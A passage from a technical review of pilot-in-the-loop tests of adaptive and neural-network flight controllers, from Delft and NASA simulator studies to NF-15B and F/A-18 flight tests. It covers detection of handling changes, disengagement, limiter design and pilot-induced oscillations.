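Plaetinck and colleagues tested two algorithms on the same recordings. Each estimated the participant's control gains from the stick movements and flagged a lasting shift. In runs with a change, the participants were right 88 percent of the time, the more accurate algorithm 57 to 58 percent, and the other 42 to 43 percent. But when the less accurate algorithm was right about a gradual change, its median detection came about 4.4 seconds before the participants' median report. The comparison favours the algorithms somewhat, because it excludes their very late detections but includes the participants' late button presses. The result still suggests that people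 often change how they fly before they can report that the aircraft has changed, as other Delft experiments also found.

### Flying while the controller is still adapting

Anna Trujillo and Irene Gregory at NASA's Langley Research Center first studied which changes in an aircraft's response give pilots the most trouble. *Piloting Changes to Changing Aircraft Dynamics* (2011) reports an experiment in which four pilots each flew 35 pitch-tracking runs of 30 seconds, without an adaptive controller. The aircraft's response differed from run to run but stayed constant within each one. Trujillo and Gregory varied the damping, natural frequency, gain and time delay of the pitch response, as well as its "zero location", which affects how much the pitch rate keeps building after the first reaction to the stick.

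| Property of the pitch response | Setting | Average tracking error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency | 0.5 Hz | 2.46 |
| | 1.0 Hz | 1.70 |
| | 1.5 Hz | 1.64 |
| Added time delay | None | 1.85 |
| | 75 milliseconds | 1.70 |
| | 150 milliseconds | 2.28 |

Pilots did at least as well with a 75-millisecond delay as with none, but worse with a 150-millisecond delay. Their Cooper-Harper ratings also shifted towards Levels 2 and 3 with the longer delay. They described runs as "PIO prone" only at the lowest natural frequency, and most often when the delay was also 150 milliseconds. This suggests that an aircraft can seem acceptable with either a slow response or some delay, but become troublesome when a controller adds delay to a slow response. Combining a low frequency with a high zero location also causes problems, because the pilot can then hardly judge from the nose's first movement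 how fast it will end up moving.

Differences between pilots were larger than the effect of any single property. The least experienced, with under 600 flight hours, had the largest errors. Individual pilots also varied from run to run. Trujillo and Gregory fitted a simple pilot model to 13 runs that one pilot flew with identical dynamics. Even without one outlier, the pilot's gain ranged from 0.51 to 1.11. A monitor that looks for signs of controller trouble in the pilot's stick movements would have to distinguish them from this ordinary variation.

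The group then added a simulated adaptive controller and varied how long it took to settle after a failure. Trujillo and Gregory described the experiment in *Wetware, Hardware, or Software Incapacitation* (2014). The aircraft was in cruise, and as the participant started a climb, descent or turn, a control surface stuck or began to move slowly by itself. The controller restored a settled response in zero (as fast as the processor allowed), three or seven seconds, or never adapted. The data cover 17 participants.

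Two other papers, which probably describe the same experiment, draw different conclusions about the best adaptation time. Trujillo and Gregory (2013), in *Adaptive Controller Adaptation Time and Available Control Authority Effects on Piloting*, found that the controller reduced workload and improved ratings of controllability. The version with a three-second adaptation time improved these ratings and the lateral and longitudinal errors the most. *Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior* reports that pitch errors, roll errors and stick inputs rose with adaptation time, and recommends adapting as fast as possible.

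The papers may use different error measures, since a pilot can hold an attitude well and still drift from the flight path. There is also some evidence that near-instant adaptation itself affects pilots. In the 2014 paper, Trujillo and Gregory tracked how each participant's stick movements related to the commands on the display. This relationship shifted during the failure and then moved back towards its earlier value. They expected the largest shift when the controller never adapted, but did not find it there, and participants changed their behaviour even when the controller adapted almost instantly. Trujillo and Gregory could not explain this. An abrupt change of response may itself disturb pilots, even when the new response is better.

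The added stick inputs matter because they came while the controller was still adapting. In the earlier roll example, an oscillation began because the pilot and the controller both compensated for the same weak ailerons. *Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior* provides some evidence that people add their own correction during adaptation, but it does not report that oscillations followed.

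The Delft delays suggest why pilots might switch off a controller that takes seven seconds to adapt. The typical Delft participant noticed a sudden change after about five seconds, by which time a three-second controller would have finished adapting. A pilot who noticed the change then and switched off a seven-second controller would lose a correction that needed only about two more seconds. The comparison is rough because the Delft task involved a different aircraft and a different kind of change, but it suggests that telling pilots how long adaptation should take might prevent some unnecessary disengagements.

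A cockpit display could give the pilot such information, but reading it takes attention. The 2013 experiment also tested displays that showed what percentage of the available safe flight envelope a manoeuvre was using. With these displays, altitude errors and mental demand rose and ratings of controllability fell slightly, though adaptation time had a larger effect. Trujillo and Gregory argue that better awareness of the aircraft's remaining capability may outweigh these drawbacks.

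### Adaptive control of a damaged airliner

In 1992 El Al Flight 1862, a Boeing 747 cargo aircraft, lost both engines on its right wing after taking off from Amsterdam and crashed into an apartment building. *Piloted Simulator Evaluation Results of New Fault-Tolerant Flight Control Algorithm* (Lombaerts, Smaili and colleagues, 2010) reports a test of an adaptive controller in a simulation that used flight data from the accident aircraft. The controller re-estimated the aircraft's behaviour as it flew, a method called indirect adaptation, and fed the estimate into a dynamic inversion.

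Five professional 747 pilots, averaging about 15,000 flight hours, flew both the adaptive controller and the 747's classical mechanical and hydraulic system in a moving-base simulator at Delft. Half started on each system. After a period of normal flight, the experimenters introduced one of three failures: the engines separated from the right wing, the rudder ran to its limit, or the horizontal stabilizer shifted by two degrees and pushed the nose down. The pilots then changed altitude, banked to 20 degrees in each direction and flew an instrument approach down to 500 feet above the ground.

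The adaptive controller dealt with the stabilizer failure so well that one pilot said the aircraft felt no different from an undamaged one. Under classical control, the pilots had to hold a steady pitch input for the rest of the flight. Such good handling under the adaptive controller could make switching it off hazardous, because a pilot who did not know about the failure would have no reason to expect the nose to drop. However, a cockpit display showed the positions of the elevators, ailerons and rudders, so a pilot who looked could have seen that the elevators were in an unusual position.

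After the engine separation, the pilots' lateral ratings for joining the approach path fell to Level 2 under classical control but stayed at about Level 1 under adaptive control. After the rudder failure, the pilots did not have to make any extra inputs under adaptive control, and every measure of their workload was lower, yet they still rated the aircraft Level 2. The aircraft had settled into a constant bank or sideslip to balance the jammed rudder. Lombaerts and colleagues think the pilots found this attitude disturbing, especially because their own control inputs weren't causing it.

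Workload alone would poorly predict which controller a pilot might switch off, because an aircraft that flies slightly sideways with no pedal input looks wrong. A pilot who has not been following the failure could easily blame the controller and switch off the correction that keeps the aircraft steady.

Lombaerts and colleagues measured physical workload by the forces on the controls and the size of the pilots' movements. After a failure, both were clearly lower with the adaptive controller. Mental workload is harder to infer from stick movements. The speed of the movements did not differ decisively. Control power, which combines force and speed, was generally lower with the adaptive controller but varied a good deal between pilots. The pilots had little practice with the controller and did not repeat the runs, so some of this variation came from their still learning to fly it.

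One pilot did not realize that the pedals commanded a sideslip angle through the adaptive controller, and pushed them much harder than the others did. The misunderstanding emerged only at the end of the run. In an operational aircraft, the resulting response could easily have looked like a controller fault.

The most serious event also involved the adaptive controller. After the engine separation, one pilot let the speed fall to slightly above 100 metres per second, or roughly 195 knots, on an approach planned for 270 knots. The aircraft began to roll to the right, and the pilot could hardly stop it. Adding power made the roll worse because the only working engines were on the left wing. The pilot eventually stabilized the aircraft, but was then too low and slow to line up with the runway.

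Under classical control, having to make increasingly large inputs might have warned the pilot that control was running out. The adaptive controller made those inputs itself until it had little authority left. Lombaerts and colleagues conclude that pilots would benefit from information about their remaining control authority and safe flight envelope. The Langley displays provided such information but increased mental demand. An average over ordinary manoeuvres includes this added demand from every run, but reflects the benefit only if someone comes close to losing control.

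### Trust and who decides on a handover

The US Army's study of automation and trust is more recent and had more participants, but it did not involve flight control. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 Army aviators on four simultaneous desktop tasks. The aviators responded to warning lights, tuned radios, managed fuel pumps and used a joystick to keep a moving circle on a target, which resembles basic tracking.

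In an experiment by Vogl and colleagues, software estimated each aviator's workload from the combination of tasks under way and used the estimate to determine when automation should take a task or return it. In the voluntary condition, the software coloured a switch to suggest the change, and the aviator decided. In the forced condition, it made the change and the aviator could not reverse it. The researchers tested each method with a transparent display, which had a panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds for action, and with an opaque display, which lacked the panel. Every aviator flew all four combinations for ten minutes each. The automation scored about 80 percent on three tasks and 85 percent on tracking, so leaving everything to it was not the best strategy.

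| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload on NASA-TLX (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Understanding of the current situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Prediction of what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
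| Rated trust in the automation's performance (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparent displays increased workload, and they recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default. The recommendation about displays is hard to reconcile with their averages. The aviators' workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays. The conclusion about workload depends on a combination of ten measures, and only two of these, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, differed significantly on their own. Vogl and colleagues say that higher values on both mean better performance, and both were higher with the transparent display. The aviators also predicted what would happen next more accurately with the transparent display, although Vogl and colleagues write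 in the report's summary that prediction was better with opaque displays. The aviators did understand the current situation better with opaque displays, mostly when handovers were forced.

The evidence for voluntary handovers is firmer. With both displays, the aviators understood the situation better when handovers were voluntary, perhaps because a person who has just agreed to a change knows that it has happened. They were somewhat worse at recalling simple details, such as which warning lights were on. An automatic monitor that disengages a learned flight controller without asking the pilot is making a forced handover. The Army results suggest that the pilot may then need extra time to work out what is flying the aircraft, just when the aircraft's response has changed. Asking for consent would also take time, and a monitor that acts within a second to stop an oscillation could not wait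 for the pilot's answer.

The trust questionnaire showed no significant effect of either the display or the handover method. Vogl and colleagues base their conclusion that voluntary handovers improve trust on a combined measure that includes where the aviators looked. When the measures were tested separately, only the time spent looking at the automated fuel task differed significantly, and aviators looked at it longer when handovers were forced. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as distrust, but even an aviator who trusted the automation completely would have had good reason to watch the task closely, because in the forced condition the software could return it at any moment and the aviator could not take it back.

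The voluntary condition came closest of any in these experiments to letting people switch a system off, since the aviators could take back a task whenever they liked. Vogl and colleagues report that automation was in use for an average of 15 percent of the time with the opaque display and 9 percent with the transparent one. The variation between aviators was larger than either average, so a few probably used automation heavily while many hardly used it. These figures don't show how often anyone switched automation off or why. Taking back a fuel task also carries far less risk than disengaging a flight controller.

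### Surprise and the limits of a simulator

In the airliner study, the experimenters chose which control system the pilots flew. Participants in the Langley experiment likewise did not choose the "never adapts" condition. The Delft participants pressed a button when a pilot might start to consider disengaging, but the button did not affect the aircraft. A closer test of the decision to switch off a controller would give pilots a working disengage switch and present the same symptom sometimes with a faulty controller and sometimes with damage that the controller was correcting. The experimenters could then count how often pilots switched off a working controller, how often they left a faulty one on, and how often they eased off the stick first.

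Such a test would also have to surprise pilots, which is difficult once they have agreed to take part. Researchers distinguish surprise, which is realizing that events do not match one's expectations, from startle, an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense such as a bang. A failed engine can cause both. A controller that slowly adapts to the wrong response may not startle the pilot at all, and the surprise may come only when the pilot commands a sharp manoeuvre.

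Lombaerts and colleagues told the pilots which failure was coming and when, because they wanted ratings of how the damaged aircraft handled afterwards. In their preliminary tests, pilots using classical control had worked hard to recover from the upset and find a new way to fly, while those using adaptive control had needed to do almost nothing. The warning therefore probably made the adaptive controller's advantage look smaller than it would be in an unexpected failure. It may also have hidden a disadvantage of adaptive control, since a pilot who doesn't have to respond to a failure may not notice it.

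Although the pilots had the warning and knew the rudder had failed, some still pushed the pedals out of habit to stop the yaw. Some took a while to realize that the pedals no longer had any useful effect. This is a reason to be cautious about procedures that ask a pilot to do something unfamiliar with a learned controller in the first few seconds, even after a clear briefing.

Simulators also leave out some of what a pilot feels. The Delft detection experiment used a fixed cockpit, so participants could not feel the change through the seat. The airliner simulator moved, but the experimenters scaled its motion down to half or less because the failures were sometimes violent enough to reach its limits. Its control column did not reproduce the changing forces of a real 747, which Lombaerts and colleagues think may have made the pilots less effective. These cues might help a pilot in a real aircraft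 notice trouble sooner, but a strong sideways acceleration could make the right switch harder to find.

The approaches ended at 500 feet because no one had a realistic model of the damaged aircraft close to the ground. Lombaerts and colleagues assumed that a pilot who reached that height with the aircraft stable could probably have landed. A pilot would also have the least room to recover from a disengagement transient in those last 500 feet.

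## Flight tests of the neural network controller on NASA's NF-15B

NASA's NF-15B flights provide the most complete record of pilots flying the same aircraft with a learning controller on and off. In 2006, two test pilots repeatedly flew the same tasks while software simulated damage to the flight controls, and they rated the handling with and without the network. Unlike most of the simulator participants, they could compare the two versions within minutes. However, the test card specified when the network was on.

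An earlier system had flown on the same aircraft in 1999. According to the magazine Tech Briefs, engineers had trained its neural network beforehand on wind-tunnel data, and the network gave the controller estimates of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The pilot could switch quickly back to a conventional mode. FlightGlobal reported that NASA made 15 flights in four weeks and was pleased with the results, although the nose overshot a little and some pilots found the system "a bit sloppy". The task was harder for the 2006 networks because they learned during flight.

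### Three networks and two kinds of failure

The NF-15B has two extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wing, and its fly-by-wire controls have no mechanical backup. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes the second-generation controller. It combined the reference models, dynamic inversion and feedback discussed earlier with three neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. The networks added corrections when the errors were larger than the feedback could comfortably handle.

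The networks adjusted their weights 80 times a second using a rule like the one in the earlier roll example, with an extra term to restrain the weights' growth. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, explain that the learning also had dead zones, ranges of error that triggered no adaptation, which kept the networks from constantly adjusting to small errors. To set these ranges, engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with a healthy aircraft and added 20 percent to the errors they observed. They also limited the size of the weights for the first flights.

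One simulated failure made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The canards normally move with the angle of attack, and the aircraft is unstable without this feedback. The test team multiplied the feedback gain by a number below 1. In 2006 they went as far as −0.5, which made the canards move in the opposite direction from normal.

The other failure froze the left stabilator, the left half of the horizontal tail, either at its steady-flight (trim) position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that, with the stabilator frozen and the network off, moving the stick fore and aft produced more roll than pitch. The project aimed to show that the network could improve the failed aircraft's handling by one Cooper-Harper level.

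### Turning the network on and off

Larson and colleagues explain that one menu on the cockpit display selected the flight limits, another the failure and a third the network. Fully engaging the controller could take 14 switch and button actions. The control room cleared the pilot or the flight test engineer to make each selection. That person then confirmed the selection aloud, and the control room checked it against data from the aircraft. According to Bomben and colleagues, the sequence seemed intuitive after enough training.

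Bomben and colleagues report that the pilot could disengage the system in three ways, but they do not describe them. Automatic monitors could also disengage it. Having to repeat even part of the engagement sequence to turn the system back on would give a pilot some reason not to switch it off over a slight suspicion that something was wrong.

"Network off" in the ratings means the pilot was still flying the research controller, with its dynamic inversion and feedback, but without learning. Disengaging the controller returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws. This apparently also ended the simulated failure, since Bomben and colleagues describe it as a transition to the baseline aircraft. If so, a pilot in difficulty could get a healthy aircraft back by pressing a switch, which would not be possible if the stabilator had really jammed.

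### The floating limiter

The networks ran on a single computer with no backup. The engineers worried most about a hardover, in which a faulty network suddenly commands a large control-surface movement and holds it. Their first monitor disengaged the network when the aircraft exceeded set limits, such as those on acceleration or roll rate. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor acted at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. Larson and colleagues then added a floating limiter, a monitor that checked the network's commands and could act before the aircraft had fully responded. With this limiter, the peak was about 2.3 g.

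The limiter works in four steps:

1. When the network engages, the limiter places a window around the network's command. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed.
2. The window drifts slowly to keep the command at its centre. This lets a gradual correction grow large, as it must when the controller retrims the aircraft around a frozen stabilator.
3. If the command moves quickly in one direction and reaches the edge of the window, the limiter slows it to the window's drift rate, stops the learning and starts a timer.
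4. If the command is still at the edge when the timer runs out, the limiter disengages the network. It also does so at once if the command crosses a fixed outer limit.

Larson and colleagues list the settings for a later version of the system. The pitch command is an angular acceleration, measured in degrees per second squared. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the window could eventually drift by 90 of these units each second. They give a figure of 52 units for the window. Suppose this is the distance from its centre to its edge, and a faulty network's command rises by 350 units a second. The command gains 260 units a second on the window and reaches the edge after 0.2 seconds. The pitch timer adds another 0.1 seconds, so the limiter disengages the network after 0.3 seconds, probably before a pilot could find the switch. A command that rises by 80 units a second never reaches the edge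 and can keep growing until it meets the outer limit at 300 units.

A healthy network can also produce a fast command in one direction if the pilot pulls the stick back hard, because the stick input affects its output. The limiter cannot distinguish this from a fault. Larson and colleagues say that the pilot must therefore pull the stick back no faster than the window can drift. They consider this a reasonable compromise because it still allows normal manoeuvres. Bomben and colleagues report no nuisance disengagements during normal flying, but a few when the pilots flew aggressively.

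This restriction is awkward for a controller that learns from manoeuvring. The networks' output depended on how aggressively the pilot flew, and the team added a training manoeuvre, a series of quick fore-and-aft stick movements, to speed up the learning. A pilot trying to regain control of a damaged aircraft might fly in a way that causes the limiter to remove the networks' contribution.

The limiter offers less protection against PIO. With the same assumed settings, a command that swings by 40 units in each direction stays inside the window and never starts the timer. The pilot may then be the only one who can recognize the oscillation and stop it.

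### What the pilots reported

The pilots rated the handling at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. In the formation task, they tried to keep the NF-15B's wingtip missile launcher lined up with part of an F-18's canopy. They also moved out of position and then returned more and more aggressively. In the tracking task, they stayed 1,000 to 1,500 feet behind an F-18 through a 3 g turn and held a gun sight on it. Each pilot flew the healthy aircraft first, then the aircraft with the failure and the network off, and then with the failure and the network on.

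The table gives the ratings for fine tracking, which means holding a precise position after reaching it. Pilot B often rated pitch and lateral control separately.

| Task and stabilator position | Pilot | Cooper-Harper, network off | Cooper-Harper, network on | PIO, network off | PIO, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation, trim | A | 5 on first flight, 3 on second | 3 | 4 on first flight, 3 on second | 4, then 3 |
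| Formation, trim | B | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 lateral | 4 | 2 pitch, 4 lateral |
| Formation, 2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Formation, 2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 lateral | 2 | 2 pitch, 5 lateral |
| Formation, 4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Formation, 4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 lateral | 2 | 2 pitch, 2 lateral |
| 3 g tracking, trim | A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
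| 3 g tracking, trim | B | 4 pitch, 5 lateral | 3 to 5 pitch, 4.5 lateral | 2 pitch, 2 lateral | 5 pitch, 1 lateral |

In formation with the stabilator frozen at trim and the network on, Pilot B gave the aircraft a lateral rating of 7, which is Level 3. With the network off, he had given a single rating of 4 for both axes, so the comparison is imperfect. His pitch control was less prone to PIO with the network on, but aggressive pitch corrections now set off an oscillation in roll. A pilot flying close to another aircraft would probably not think the improvement in pitch was worth it.

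During 3 g tracking with the same failure, his PIO rating for pitch rose from 2 to 5, the level at which a pilot has to release or freeze the stick. Pilot B said he did not feel a PIO tendency when he flew more gently, so easing off might have been enough to stop it. Bomben and colleagues describe planned disengagements and trips of the limiter, but they do not report that he ever switched the network off because of an oscillation.

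Pilot A, however, found that with the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, the network removed the aircraft's sluggishness and he no longer felt the unwanted roll. The measurements partly support him. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes calculated that the network cut the roll caused by fore-and-aft stick movements by about 30 percent near the aircraft's natural frequency, and the peak of the pitch response moved from about 2.1 to nearly 3 rad/s. The response was still outside the envelope within which added dynamics are unnoticeable.

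With the stabilator frozen at trim, the aircraft was at first more prone to pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) with the network on, but Pilot A reported that it handled much better after about 30 seconds of formation flying. The network's recorded weights also changed considerably around that time. A pilot who switched the network off after ten seconds would have missed the improvement, but would have lost little in this test, because the PIO rating only returned to the 3 that Pilot A had given with the network off.

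The network's benefit was clearer with the canard failure. At the −0.5 setting, turning the network on improved Pilot A's PIO rating in formation from 4 to 1 and Pilot B's fine-tracking rating from 4 to 2. In 3 g tracking, however, Pilot B found that the network made lateral control worse. The benefit of keeping the network on therefore depended on the kind of damage, which a pilot in a real emergency might not know.

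### Why the pilots disagreed

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found part of the explanation in the network's weights. They took the values at the end of each formation run, held them constant in a mathematical model of the aircraft, and calculated its response to the stick. In the two runs for which Pilot B had given a lateral rating of 7, the roll response fell unusually sharply above 4 to 5 rad/s.

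Most of this came from a weight that fed roll information into the pitch network. The weight also reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot moved the stick sideways. When Bosworth and Williams-Hayes set it to zero in the model of the 2-degree run, the roll response looked more normal, but more of the pitching returned. Increasing the magnitude of a different weight, in the roll network, from 0.15 to 0.5 restored the roll response with no apparent drawback.

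The roll network had not made this correction in flight because its dead zone kept it from learning from small errors. The formation task mainly involves pitch, and the roll errors stayed too small even during the roll PIO. The earlier theory had suggested that a monitor using only the tracking error could miss a PIO, and on the NF-15B the learning algorithm also failed to respond to one.

The two pilots started with the same software, but by the end of a run the weights reflected how each had flown, so they were not rating quite the same controller. Pilot A also tended to give more favourable ratings, so some of the disagreement may be a matter of judgement. Still, one pilot's good experience with such a controller gives the next pilot only limited reassurance, even with the same failure and task.

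### How fear of disengagement shaped the tests

In formation flight, the NASA team kept a lateral gap of two aircraft widths, wider than pilots would normally have flown, in case the system disengaged unexpectedly and the NF-15B lurched. The team also did not freeze the stabilator more than 4 degrees from trim, because at larger angles a sudden return to the baseline aircraft could have caused an excessive transient. A detected fault or the wake of another aircraft might have triggered that return.

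Before the handling tests, the pilots deliberately disengaged the system in 3 g turns, half-stick rolls and 3 g rolling reversals. Bomben and colleagues describe every transient as benign. This is reassuring about disengagement within the limits the team had chosen, but it isn't evidence about the larger failures the team had ruled out.

Because the simulated failures were limited in size, the research controller coped with them fairly well even without learning, which left little for the network to improve. Bomben and colleagues say that this made the network's full contribution difficult to determine. The team therefore learned least about severe damage, where switching off a helpful controller would do the most harm.

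### Pilots who got used to the failures

Pilot A first flew with the stabilator frozen at trim and the network off, on a flight that ended early because of a fault in a control channel. He found the aircraft unpredictable in pitch and prone to pilot-induced oscillation (PIO), and rated fine tracking 5. On a later flight, he rated the same failure 3, still without the network, and gave it another 3 when he then flew with the network on. The network had therefore improved the handling from Level 2 to Level 1 compared with his first flight, but made no difference compared with his second.

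Bosworth and Williams-Hayes think that the pilots had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. When a pilot meant to correct only the pitch, he would unconsciously move the stick diagonally, which cancelled some of the roll. The pilot and the learned controller were both compensating for the same fault. The diagonal movements may also have affected what the network learned, since they made pitch and roll occur together.

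Each pilot flew a failure with the network off before turning it on, so practice should usually have favoured the network. This makes Pilot B's low ratings hard to attribute to unfamiliarity with the damaged aircraft. However, he may have learned a technique without the network that worked badly once the network began making its own corrections.

Bomben and colleagues suggest having guest pilots fly only the larger failures, without first getting used to smaller ones. This would better capture first impressions, although the guests, like the pilots in the airliner simulator, would still know that a failure was coming. Bomben and Smolka were the project's pilots, and a project pilot had helped design the cockpit interface. Such pilots probably understood the controller, and how to switch it off, much better than an ordinary squadron pilot would.

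### Later flights and a revised network

The team later tested larger canard failures. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports flights at multipliers down to −1.75 without learning and −1.5 with it. At −1.75 the aircraft was barely stable. At −1.5 the network increased the phase margin of the pitch control loop from 17 to 46 degrees. Dividing these margins by the measured crossover frequencies gives the extra delay the loop could tolerate, which rose from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds. By the same calculation, the network slightly reduced the tolerable delay at the milder multiplier of −0.5, from 0.24 to 0.21 seconds.

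This consistency could mislead a pilot about how much the aircraft depended on the network. If the damage were real, the aircraft might feel much the same at −0.5 and −1.5 while the network was on, but switching it off would be far more hazardous at −1.5. The pilots had not finished the formation and tracking tasks when Bosworth wrote the paper, so the paper has no ratings showing whether they noticed.

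The weights also did not settle, especially with the larger failures. When a pilot repeated a series of increasingly rapid stick movements at −1.5, the network kept raising the control gain. The pitch response followed the reference model more closely but began to show a resonance at about 15 rad/s. Practice would not necessarily make this controller more predictable to a pilot, because vigorous flying could keep changing it.

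A revised controller, Gen2a, dealt with some of the causes of pilot-induced oscillation (PIO). In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues trace much of the problem to using the feedback controller's output as an input to the network. The same error drove both this input and the learning, so the corresponding weight tended to grow in only one direction. Delays of 50 to 60 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer added errors that the network could not remove. If nothing restrained the weight, the growing gain would cause an oscillation, and the resulting errors would make the weight grow even faster.

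Burken and colleagues say that such an oscillation could continue after the pilot stopped giving commands. In that case, letting go of the stick, the first step suggested earlier, would not be enough, and the pilot would have to disengage the network.

The engineers removed the troublesome input and gave each axis a single, smaller dead zone. They slowed learning during large commands and when the network's estimated confidence was low. They also made the weights decay over time and used sideslip to guide the yaw network. In rolls from one bank angle to another with the stabilator frozen at trim, the largest roll-rate error was about 7 degrees per second with the revised network, compared with about 14 with the older network or without learning.

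For fine tracking in formation with this failure, the average Cooper-Harper rating was 4 without learning, 5 with the 2006 network and 3 with Gen2a. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data. The engineers had redesigned the controller after studying how the old one handled the same kind of failure. Bomben and colleagues had already warned that the 2006 system needed so much tuning that it contradicted the promise of coping with unforeseen failures. Gen2a's better ratings show that the engineers could correct a problem they had found in flight, but a pilot whose aircraft has a new kind of damage could still be the first to discover how the network responds.

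## Later adaptive controllers in piloted flight tests

After the NF-15B's neural networks, which had needed a lot of tuning, NASA tried much simpler adaptive controllers on a modified F/A-18 fighter, finishing the flights in January 2011. Pavlock, Larson and Less explain in *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research* that engineers normally qualify flight software by checking that it responds predictably, which is much easier when its gains are fixed or scheduled. The team wanted to know whether a controller simple enough to pass ordinary tests would still help a damaged aircraft.

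### Three controllers of rising complexity

The engineers added each adaptive controller to a baseline controller that used dynamic inversion. In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues tried to limit the number of settings to tune, the mathematical elements that needed special care, and the inputs and outputs whose failures they would have to examine.

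| Controller | Label in the papers | How it adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | sMRAC | Adjusts one number each for pitch and roll |
| Restrained | onMRAC | Adjusts the same numbers, with limits on how readily they change |
| Extended | onMRAC+ | Adjusts a second number in each axis to counter outside disturbances and coupling between axes |

In roll, the simple controller multiplies the measured roll rate, p, by an adjustable number, θ, and adds the result to the command. Leaving out constants, θ changes at the rate

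Γ · e · p

where Γ is the learning rate and e is the tracking error. In simulation, rapid pilot commands could make this controller adapt too far. The control surfaces then reached their maximum speed and the aircraft became unstable. For the restrained controller, the engineers changed the rule to

Γ · (e · p − ν · p² · θ) / (1 + N · p²)

The term with ν pulls θ back as θ grows, and the denominator slows learning when the aircraft is rolling fast. These changes fixed one problem but made the controller harder to test, because they added two more settings to tune, ν and N.

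In some tasks the pilots followed another aircraft through a 2 g turn, and in others they held a position behind it. They rated separately how well they could reach the target and how well they could stay on it. Different pilots flew different failures, usually two for each.

| Simulated condition | Pilots who flew the adaptive controllers | Effect of adaptation on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy aircraft | 1 | Still Level 1 with the simple and restrained controllers, but Level 2 with the extended one when reaching the target |
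| Pitch damping reduced by 80 percent | 2 | Better when reaching the target, with little or no change when staying on it |
| Roll damping reduced by 117 percent, which reverses it | 2 | Better when reaching the target, and back to Level 1 when staying on it with the extended controller |
| Sideways stick movement also pitches the aircraft | 3 | As good as a healthy aircraft when staying on the target with the extended controller |
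| Left half of the tail frozen near trim | 2 | No clear trend |

The last two rows come from *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, by Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues. When sideways stick movement also pitched the aircraft, the pilots compensated by moving the stick diagonally. With the extended controller, one pilot needed only about half as much pitch correction for a given roll input. If he had switched adaptation off mid-task, he would suddenly have needed about twice as much.

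One pilot said that with the tail frozen, the extended controller made the aircraft feel like a "normal Hornet", apart from some sensitivity in pitch. The other still found it unpredictable, although adaptation had greatly reduced his roll errors. With reduced pitch damping, the restrained controller brought one pilot's tracking error back to about the level of a healthy aircraft, but he rated the handling 5, against 2 for the healthy aircraft.

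### An oscillation that changed the value of switching off

The most serious adverse interaction occurred in formation, with reduced roll damping and the restrained controller. The test aircraft flew too close to the wake of the aircraft ahead, which produced a steady roll error. At first θ had the right value to cancel the failure. As the aircraft rolled one way, the steady error drove θ towards zero, which brought back the failure's effect. About two seconds later the aircraft rolled the same way again, and θ moved to the right magnitude but the wrong sign. Hanson and colleagues say this roughly doubled the effect of the failure and set off a severe pilot-induced oscillation (PIO).

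If the pilot had removed only the learned correction at the start, the whole failure would have returned. Removing it once θ had reached zero would have made little difference, and removing it when the oscillation began would have halved the failure's effect. The right decision therefore changed within a few seconds, too quickly for the pilot to work out from the motion what the controller had learned.

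The pilot repeated the task and got a usable rating, though from the tracking data he seems to have flown more gently the second time. Hanson and colleagues suggest filtering steady signals out of the learning in roll, a method that had already worked in pitch.

The F/A-18's pilots could disengage the research system in several ways from the cockpit, and software disengaged it automatically if the aircraft left a restricted range of flight conditions. Pavlock and colleagues say that this automatic limit made the team less dependent on the pilot's reaction time. The pilots tested both manual and automatic disengagement during early check flights. Both restored the standard F/A-18 control laws, which ended the simulated failure. The papers describe no disengagement prompted by poor handling, even in the severe PIO.

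Hanson and colleagues describe adaptation as a mode that a pilot would turn on in an emergency. On a healthy aircraft, the extended controller's second number altered the pitch command itself and made the response to the stick less predictable. Keeping adaptation off until an emergency would avoid these problems, but the pilot would have to turn it on soon after the damage, with the kind of manual switch that Rushby thought pilots would never use.

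### Ratings for annoyance

A pilot can find a controller irritating even when it helps with the task. *Complexity and Pilot Workload Metrics for the Evaluation of Adaptive Flight Controls* (Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, 2014) introduced a nuisance rating scale for annoying changes that an adaptive controller makes to an aircraft's motion or to how its systems operate. A small twitch in level flight might annoy a pilot without affecting the performance or compensation that a Cooper-Harper rating is based on.

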